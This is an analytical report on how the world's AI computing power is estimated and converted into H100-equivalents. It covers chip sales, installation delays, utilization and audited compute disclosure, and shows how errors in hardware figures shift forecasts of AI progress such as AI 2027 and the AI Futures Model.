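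About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

#### The leading labs' share

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest AI developers had at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity |
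| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | SpaceX's filings and data-center records |

Converting gigawatts into H100e requires assuming which chips a company runs. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts and a GB200 about 2.09. One gigawatt can power 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.2 million if they are GB200s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

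The five labs' total is 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks was running at the time. These figures assume that it takes three months to install a chip after its sale. If it takes six months, only about 12 million H100e was running, the estimates for Google and Meta would also shrink, and the labs' share would be about 47%. The labs therefore probably had under half of the total, although the Google and Meta figures are weak. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of Google's computing power could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

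The labs' share has probably risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the computing power of new chips.

### One Huawei fleet converted three ways

Huawei's 2025 sales of the Ascend 910C show how much the choice of conversion can matter. The first conversion uses the chip's published BF16 speed of 780–800 TFLOP/s. The second uses its peak 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI could not find published and assumed was about twice the BF16 figure. The third uses the training speeds that Chen and colleagues measured against the H100, before and after tuning.

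| Conversion | H100e per chip | 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 0.80 | 480,000 |
| 8-bit peak (Epoch AI) | 0.78 | 460,000 |
| Measured training speed, tuned | 0.50 | 300,000 |
| Measured training speed, newly ported | 0.25 | 150,000 |

The two peak speeds give nearly the same estimate, but using measured speed lowers it by a third or more, which changes how the fleet ranks against others. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which holds mostly H100-generation chips, has about 276,000 H100e. Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs had 1.7 times that capacity by peak speed, about the same capacity by tuned training speed, and little more than half of it with newly ported software.

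Using the tuned ratio barely changes the ranking of countries. Huawei sold about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, under 4% of the world total. Applying the ratio to all of those sales would lower China's share by just over one percentage point.

Epoch AI considers its conversion most accurate for training, because training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. The Ascend test is evidence against this for chips with immature software, although it covered only small models on eight chips.

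For inference, the peak conversion can instead understate capacity. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. Those chips count as only 150,000 H100e, even though an H20 can generate text for a single user slightly faster than an H100. An H100e total therefore understates how many chatbot users China's chips could serve.

### Chips sold, installed, powered and busy

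The figure of 20 million H100e counts chips that makers had delivered. A delivered chip may still be in a warehouse, on its way to a server assembler, or in an unconnected rack.

Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it had cut this to weeks. New designs can take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after the servers arrived. The delay matters because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 was running.

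Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and these chips alone would draw over 10 GW. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. An operator with a limited power supply may have to leave finished racks switched off or run them below full power.

Epoch AI counts a chip as "used" by a developer if the developer can use it, even if it is idle. High demand suggests that few working chips are idle for long. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. But even a busy chip runs well below its peak speed. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 averaged 20–40% of peak, they did as much arithmetic as about 3–6 million H100s at full speed.

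### The claim that 15 GW of chips will sit dark in 2027

On August 29, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that about 15 GW of the AI compute produced in 2027 "cannot be turned on in 2027". He blamed the difficulty of finding power and the time needed to build transformers, wiring, cooling and networks. He called the figure a "consensus estimate" but named no source. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reported the post and also gave no source for the figure.

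Fifteen gigawatts of GB200 racks would provide about 18 million H100e, nearly as much computing capacity as all the chips sold through 2025. Whether that would be a large share of 2027's production depends on chip makers' output that year.

The 13 million H100e sold in 2025 needed about 13 GW, at about 1,000 H100e per megawatt. Sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, but chips also become more efficient. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity grew threefold, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, each year's new chips would need about 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's, which gives a rough estimate of 45 GW for 2027's production.

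At that growth rate, 31% of a year's chips leave the factory in the last three months. If installation takes one quarter, about 14 GW of 2027's chips would still be off at the end of the year, even without an unusual shortage. Musk's number could therefore be right and reflect only the normal installation delay.

Having 15 GW of hardware switched off would be more worrying if growth were slower, because it would imply a longer delay. If 2027's production needed only 30 GW, a one-quarter delay would leave about 9 GW switched off. Reaching 15 GW would take a delay of nearly two quarters, the top of Epoch AI's range.

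A much larger backlog is unlikely to last, because buyers would eventually stop paying for chips they can't run. Epoch AI similarly argues that if Nvidia keeps reporting healthy growth, its customers probably didn't have severe trouble installing earlier chips. Musk also has an interest in the claim, since SpaceX rents out working data centers, which are worth more when powered capacity is scarce.

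The best adjustment for a 2027 forecast is to leave out the last one or two quarters of chip sales. Also subtracting 15 GW would count the same delay twice.

### Audited compute disclosure

Companies could replace many of these estimates by publishing their own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies do this under outside audit. The records are meant to let others verify a slowdown in AI development, in which a company would move computing power from improving its models to other uses, such as serving customers.

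Under the proposal, a company records the chip type and GPU-hours for every job it runs. It converts the hours to a common unit such as H100e and sorts the jobs into those that improve its models' capabilities and those that don't. Idle chips get their own category, which covers spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. The company then publishes each category's share of the compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of its error rate. In one made-up example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 7% is idle.

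Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert one chip into another. These ratios can change the result. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 Rubin GPUs and serves customers on 300,000 GB300s:

| Conversion | Research (H100e) | Customers (H100e) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 404,000 | 758,000 | 35% |
| 8-bit peak | 884,000 | 758,000 | 54% |

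The company could report either share and still state its GPU-hours accurately. Dean and Larsen think a strict audit could achieve an error of about 6%, even against a company that tries to cheat. The gap of 19 percentage points is three times that. An auditor or regulator would have to set the ratios in advance, because the company could otherwise pick ones that made its research look smaller. If the company also published its hours for each type of chip, outsiders could redo the conversion.

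A company could also cheat in ways that don't involve the ratios, such as running research on chips outside the audited total or labeling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, and recommend stricter auditing and legal penalties for false reports. They suggest that companies start by including the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial filings.

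The scheme would be more useful to a forecaster than a chip-sales estimate, because it would show which chips a lab has running and what it uses them for. It would not show utilization, since a GPU-hour counts the same whether the chip runs at 10% or 50% of its peak.

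## Forecasting AI progress from compute

Many forecasts of AI progress start by estimating how much compute it would take to train an AI with a given ability, and then work out when a developer could afford that much. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so forecasters usually work with effective compute:

**effective compute = training compute × software efficiency**

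Software efficiency doubles when better methods or data let a developer reach the same capability with half the FLOP. If the developer also uses twice as many FLOP, effective compute quadruples. Vendor figures affect only the estimate of training compute.

### The forecasts and their hardware inputs

#### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. Cotra used estimates based on the human brain to judge how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when a developer could buy that much. The forecast also counted expected algorithmic progress as an equivalent increase in training compute. Cotra's median forecast was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

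A brain-based requirement is the number of operations that chips must carry out, so a forecast has to combine it with the price of delivered FLOP. A forecaster who calculated the price from peak speeds would underestimate it by a factor of two to five. Nothing else in the calculation would cancel this error, because the brain estimate doesn't depend on chips.

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, set the compute requirement the same way but also include the effect of AI on AI research. They divide research into many tasks and forecast how much effective compute separates an AI that can do 20% of them from one that can do them all.

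#### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its hardware projections come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* attributes a factor of 1.35 a year to better chips and 1.65 to higher production. It projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the company's share of the stock also rises.

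Dean used different measures for different parts of the forecast:

| Part of the forecast | Measure |
|---|---|
| World stock and company shares | Peak speed, from total processing performance (TPP) |
| Leading company's yearly compute budget | FP16 FLOP at 30% utilization |
| Chart of the leading company's growth | FLOP at 40% utilization |
| Serving users in 2024 | 10% utilization |
| Running AI researchers in 2027 | Memory bandwidth |

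The company's budget for 2025 can be reproduced from an average of 1 million H100e:

1 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds × 0.3 = 9.5e27 FLOP

Dean rounds this to 1e28. Using 40% instead would add a third, which the company gains in under three months at 3.4-fold growth.

Enough time has passed to compare some of the forecast with later figures:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
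|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 13 million |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| Leading company's compute, late 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Rubin's BF16 peak | 6 PFLOP/s | 4 PFLOP/s |
| Rubin's TPP | 96,000 | 140,000 |

The chip totals were slightly too low. The Rubin forecast was 50% too high in BF16 and 31% too low in TPP, because Dean expected 8-bit speed to stay at twice the 16-bit speed, but Nvidia raised it well above that.

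The forecast of training runs was less accurate. Dean projected a run of 4e27 FLOP ending in February 2026 and one of 2e28 FLOP ending in March 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% of its BF16 peak, it would need about 100 days for the first run and 520 for the second. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 1e26 FLOP, less than a fortieth of the first run, although its largest models may have taken more.

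Even so, AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). All three work at the AI Futures Project, so they are assessing their own group's scenario. If they are roughly right, some developers got most of the expected capability from far less compute per model. That discrepancy is much larger than any plausible error in utilization.

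#### The AI Futures Model

The same group's newer model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates the effective compute this requires by extending one of three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can complete (measured by the research group METR), the speedup AI gives software engineers, or AI revenue.

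Training compute in this model means delivered compute, the FLOP performed, so the formula for effective compute has no separate term for utilization. All three trends start from existing models. If a forecaster overestimates the compute of today's best model by a factor of two, the estimated requirement also doubles, because it is a multiple of that model's compute. The error cancels if it affects future models equally.

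Lifland and colleagues also offer a simpler forecast that uses no hardware figures. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the part of that multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

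#### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI measures chip stocks by 8-bit peak speed and training runs by delivered FLOP, so anyone who combines the two datasets has to convert between these measures.

The two datasets also show different growth rates. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends held, the largest runs' share of the world's compute would grow by half every year, or eightfold in five years, unless the runs also lasted longer or used their chips more efficiently. A forecaster therefore can't extend both trends for long.

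Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a central estimate that chip production could support a 9e29 FLOP training run on 100 million H100e by the end of the decade, with a range from 1e29 FLOP on 20 million to 5e30 FLOP on 400 million. At their BF16 peak, 100 million H100s would need 105 days for the central run, or seven to twelve months at 30–50% utilization. Training in FP8 would halve these times if the chips reached the same share of their FP8 peak.

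The top of the FLOP range is 50 times the bottom, and the chip range accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the run's length and each chip's speed, so uncertainty about the number of chips matters much more than uncertainty about those two.

### Constant and drifting errors

A constant error in utilization leaves a forecast's growth rate alone, but a drifting one changes it.

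Suppose the world's peak computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate You found for the chips sold each quarter. The table shows delivered compute under three assumptions, with peak capacity in the first year set to 1.

| Year | Peak capacity | Delivered at 40% | Delivered at 20% | Delivered as utilization falls from 40% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
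| 2 | 6.3 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

In the two middle columns, delivered compute doubles every nine months, the same as peak capacity. In the last column, utilization falls by about 21% a year, so delivered compute grows only 2.0-fold a year:

2.5 × (0.20 ÷ 0.40)^(1/3) = 1.98

At that rate it doubles every 12 months. A forecaster who assumed 40% throughout would be right about the first year, but their third-year estimate would be double the actual value.

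#### Which way utilization is moving

Epoch AI looked for a trend in utilization among the 22 models with estimates, as part of an analysis of what drives growth in training compute. Utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of that growth. Epoch AI did not include it among the drivers because the sample was small and the effect slight.

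Newer runs, however, suggest that utilization is falling, from 46% for PaLM in 2022 to 21% for Beam in 2026, or 18% a year. Part of that fall comes from Beam's mixture-of-experts design, which improves software efficiency by needing fewer FLOP for the same capability. Two runs by different companies also can't establish an industry trend.

With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, delivered compute would double about every eight months under the upward trend and about every twelve under the downward one. A forecaster without better evidence could reasonably assume a constant rate and test both trends.

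The move to Rubin could cause H100e totals to drift from delivered compute even if engineers do equally well on every chip. Each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e by 8-bit peak. At 10–25% of that peak, it delivers 4 to 11 times the compute of an H100 running at 40% of its BF16 peak. If most developers are near the low end, H100e totals will grow about twice as much as delivered compute during the changeover.

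Peak speed has recently understated growth in inference performance. If the two rates Li found, 4.6-fold a year for running AI agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power, continued for three years, a forecast based on peak speed would be 5.5 times too low. Much of the gain probably came from better memory and links between chips, which may not improve as quickly every year. This matters for scenarios such as AI 2027, where the number of AI researchers a company can run at once depends on inference. For that part of the forecast, Dean used memory bandwidth, a better guide than peak FLOP/s.

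### Separating number formats from other hardware gains

When a trend in speed per dollar uses each chip's fastest number format, gains from shorter formats look like gains from faster hardware. Comparing it with the BF16 trend separates the two kinds of gain.

| Chip | Year | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Fastest dense peak for training (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 312 (BF16) |
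| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 2,500 | 10,000 (NVFP4) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (NVFP4) |

From the A100 to Rubin, the highest peak speed rose 112-fold. BF16 speed rose 12.8-fold, and the move to 4-bit arithmetic accounted for the remaining factor of 8.8. Over six years, total growth averaged 2.2-fold a year, with formats contributing a factor of 1.4 and everything else a factor of 1.5. Dividing by chip prices would lower the totals but not change the contribution of formats.

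Some of the BF16 gain came from using more silicon, which costs more. Dean expected Rubin to have about 2.4 times the H100's chip area. If that was right, speed per unit of area rose by a factor of only 1.7 in BF16 and 3.7 in FP8. Dean had predicted 2.5, about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Over the three years in Dean's forecast, these gains equal 19% a year in BF16 and 54% in FP8, compared with Dean's 35%.

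Gains from shorter formats can't continue indefinitely because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post, points out, a number can't have fewer than one bit. Going from 4 bits to 1 takes two halvings. If each doubled peak performance, shorter formats could add another factor of four, which is less than four years of gains at the recent rate. A long-range forecast should therefore extend the BF16 trend and add a limited, one-time allowance for formats.

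#### When a 4-bit operation is worth a 16-bit one

FLOP totals count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, which assumes that a developer can swap one for the other and get an equally good model from the same number of tokens. Total processing performance (TPP) counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so a speedup that comes only from using shorter numbers does not raise a chip's TPP.

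The true value depends on the job. Suppose a developer does 80% of the FLOP on a GB200 in NVFP4, keeps the rest in BF16, and needs 10% more training tokens to reach the same quality:

1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 10,000 + 0.2 ÷ 2,500) = 6,250 TFLOP/s effective peak

6,250 ÷ 1.1 = 5,680 TFLOP/s of useful speed

That is 2.3 times the BF16 peak, while the specification sheet lists four times, so each advertised 4-bit FLOP is equivalent to 0.57 BF16 FLOPs.

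Evidence on whether 4-bit peak speed carries over to real training jobs is mixed. AMD's Llama 2 70B run could not reach its quality target in 4-bit alone, and Nvidia's 6,144-GPU run lost no speed when it switched back to BF16. But extra 4-bit speed helped the GB300 beat the GB200 in MLPerf. A forecaster can use the 4-bit peak for developers known to train in that format, and should use the BF16 or FP8 peak for the rest.

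### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Researchers usually can't measure algorithmic progress directly in frontier models, so they estimate how much capability grew, subtract the part that training compute explains, and credit the rest to software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since the gains include better data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a recent example, combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that have never taken the same tests. It then uses estimates of training compute to separate the two sources of progress. According to Epoch AI's article of the same name, each year developers need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

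Errors in training compute carry over to this residual in the opposite direction. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. Now suppose that outsiders have overestimated the newest models by a factor of four, as Vladimir Nesov seems to have done for Anthropic's Opus 4, but were right about models from three years earlier:

| | As estimated | After correction |
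|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Growth in software efficiency per year | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Growth in effective compute per year | 30 | 30 |
| Software's share of the growth (on a log scale) | 53% | 66% |

Both columns show the same capability gain, but the first attributes some of the software's contribution to hardware. If outsiders had overestimated the older models' compute by the same factor, neither growth rate would change. The table treats the relationship between compute and capability as known, but in practice researchers fit it to the same data, so an error in the compute estimates could distort it too.

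Anthropic's recent statements fit the second column better. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish also said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* instead attributed about two thirds of the previous decade's gains in language models to larger scale. Both accounts could be right about their own periods, and Anthropic's methods may be better than other companies'. Kaplan can see Anthropic's actual FLOP counts, so the statement is strong evidence about Claude but weaker evidence about the industry.

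#### The work of keeping utilization steady

As chips get faster and clusters larger, developers have to rewrite their software to keep the same utilization, or share of peak speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that gets 60% utilization, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips spend more time exchanging data, until its engineers bring the rate back to 60%. An outsider sees more chips at the same utilization and credits all the growth in computing to hardware.

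The company might instead call the engineers' work a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. If it had doubled its chips, a forecaster who multiplied the two gains would get threefold growth, although delivered compute only doubled. The post's writer, who acknowledges having no experience of training language models, suspects that such double counting inflates a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Amodei knows far more about what his company counts. Either way, a forecaster has to know whether a quoted efficiency rate includes better use of hardware before multiplying it by growth in chips.

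A forecast that assumes constant utilization also assumes that engineers will keep doing the work needed to maintain it. They can raise utilization, but only up to a limit. Raising it from 20% to 60% would triple delivered compute once, which equals about eight months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold per year.

#### Estimates from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ far more than compute errors can explain, mainly because they measure different things.

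| Source | Rate per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 1.3 | Core learning methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | Public methods and data, in small pretraining runs |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei (2025) | About 4 | A guess covering methods and more efficient use of hardware |
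| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 | Frontier models on many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16–60 | The least compute needed to match a given score, 2023–2025 |

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI used Epoch AI's compute estimates to draw a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The rate covers later developers catching up with a known capability, including through post-training, so it should be higher than the rate at the frontier. Choosing the models with the lowest estimated compute also tends to select those whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated, which could steepen the line if the estimates have become less certain over time.

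The cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, shows how a hardware specification can change the residual. The forum post cites researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it, using 32 "TPU v3 chips" for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat matched GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost fell by a factor of about 590.

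The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to software optimization and 8 to better data. Peak speeds provide a check on the hardware factor. If each "chip" was a board of four TPU v3s with a peak of 420 TFLOP/s, the cost per peak FLOP fell by a factor of 6.2, matching the post. That leaves a factor of 95 for software and data, or 1.9-fold a year. If each was a single chip, hardware would account for a factor of 25, leaving 24 for software and data, or 1.6-fold a year. The price and the agreement with the other factors both suggest that each was a board.

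### How far these errors move a timeline

The argument that hardware errors hardly matter starts from the speed of growth. An error of a given factor delays or advances a forecast by the time it takes effective compute to grow by that factor:

**shift in years = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

The next table gives the shift in months for errors of three sizes. An error of a factor of 1.9 is typical when a developer names its chips and dates. Using peak speed for a job that reached 40% of it gives a factor of 2.5, and Nesov's revision was a factor of 4.

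| Growth in effective compute | Error of 1.9 | Error of 2.5 | Error of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold a year (recent trend) | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 7.5-fold (compute growth slows to 1.25-fold, software continues) | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.6-fold (software slows in proportion to compute) | 16 | 23 | 35 |

The shifts are small on the recent trend compared with the disagreement among forecasters. Lifland and colleagues use the same model and evidence, but their forecasts for an Automated Coder differ by years, even when they all assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

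| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, about eight times the shift caused by mistaking peak speed for delivered speed. Much of the uncertainty in these forecasts is about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland and colleagues write that it isn't clear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

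A drift in utilization changes this only slightly. If utilization halved over three years, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year instead of 30-fold, and a milestone three years away would arrive about three months late. The drift also can't last long, because another nine years at that rate would cut utilization from 20% to 2.5%. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Missing that change would have caused a much larger forecasting error than missing the drift.

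#### When the errors do matter

The argument depends on compute continuing to grow fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the length of tasks AI can do grows in proportion to compute, because spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. In one of their projections, slower compute growth delays a milestone by seven years. Other forecasters consider it likely that AI could speed up its own development through software alone. The model rules this out, so the result is a pessimistic case.

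Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts annual growth in computing power at 3.4-fold historically, 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, and attributes the slowdown mainly to limits on chip-making equipment. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the last row of the earlier table then applies, and confusing peak and delivered speed would move a forecast by about two years, so even a modest hardware error would be worth correcting.

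Errors in hardware performance estimates can also affect forecasts of whether AI research could accelerate itself. In many models, that depends on r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce the next one sooner, even with a fixed supply of chips, while progress slows down if r is below 1.

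Suppose a forecaster estimates r at 0.9, using sixfold yearly growth in software efficiency. If the true growth is 9.5-fold, as in the corrected column of the earlier table, r rises to 1.13, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. The same compute error that moves an Automated Coder forecast by five months would change this forecast from no software explosion to a software explosion.

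Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a bias in the other direction, which arises because some methods help more in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods appear to reduce the compute needed about threefold. But the company's compute would stay nearly constant during a software intelligence explosion, so it should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, where they might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5. Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do.

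AI companies could avoid the hardware part of the problem by comparing how many FLOP each set of methods needs, since counting FLOP doesn't require a peak speed or a utilization rate. Davidson asks them to publish such measurements. Until they do, outsiders estimating r should calculate it with both a high and a low figure for the newest models' compute.
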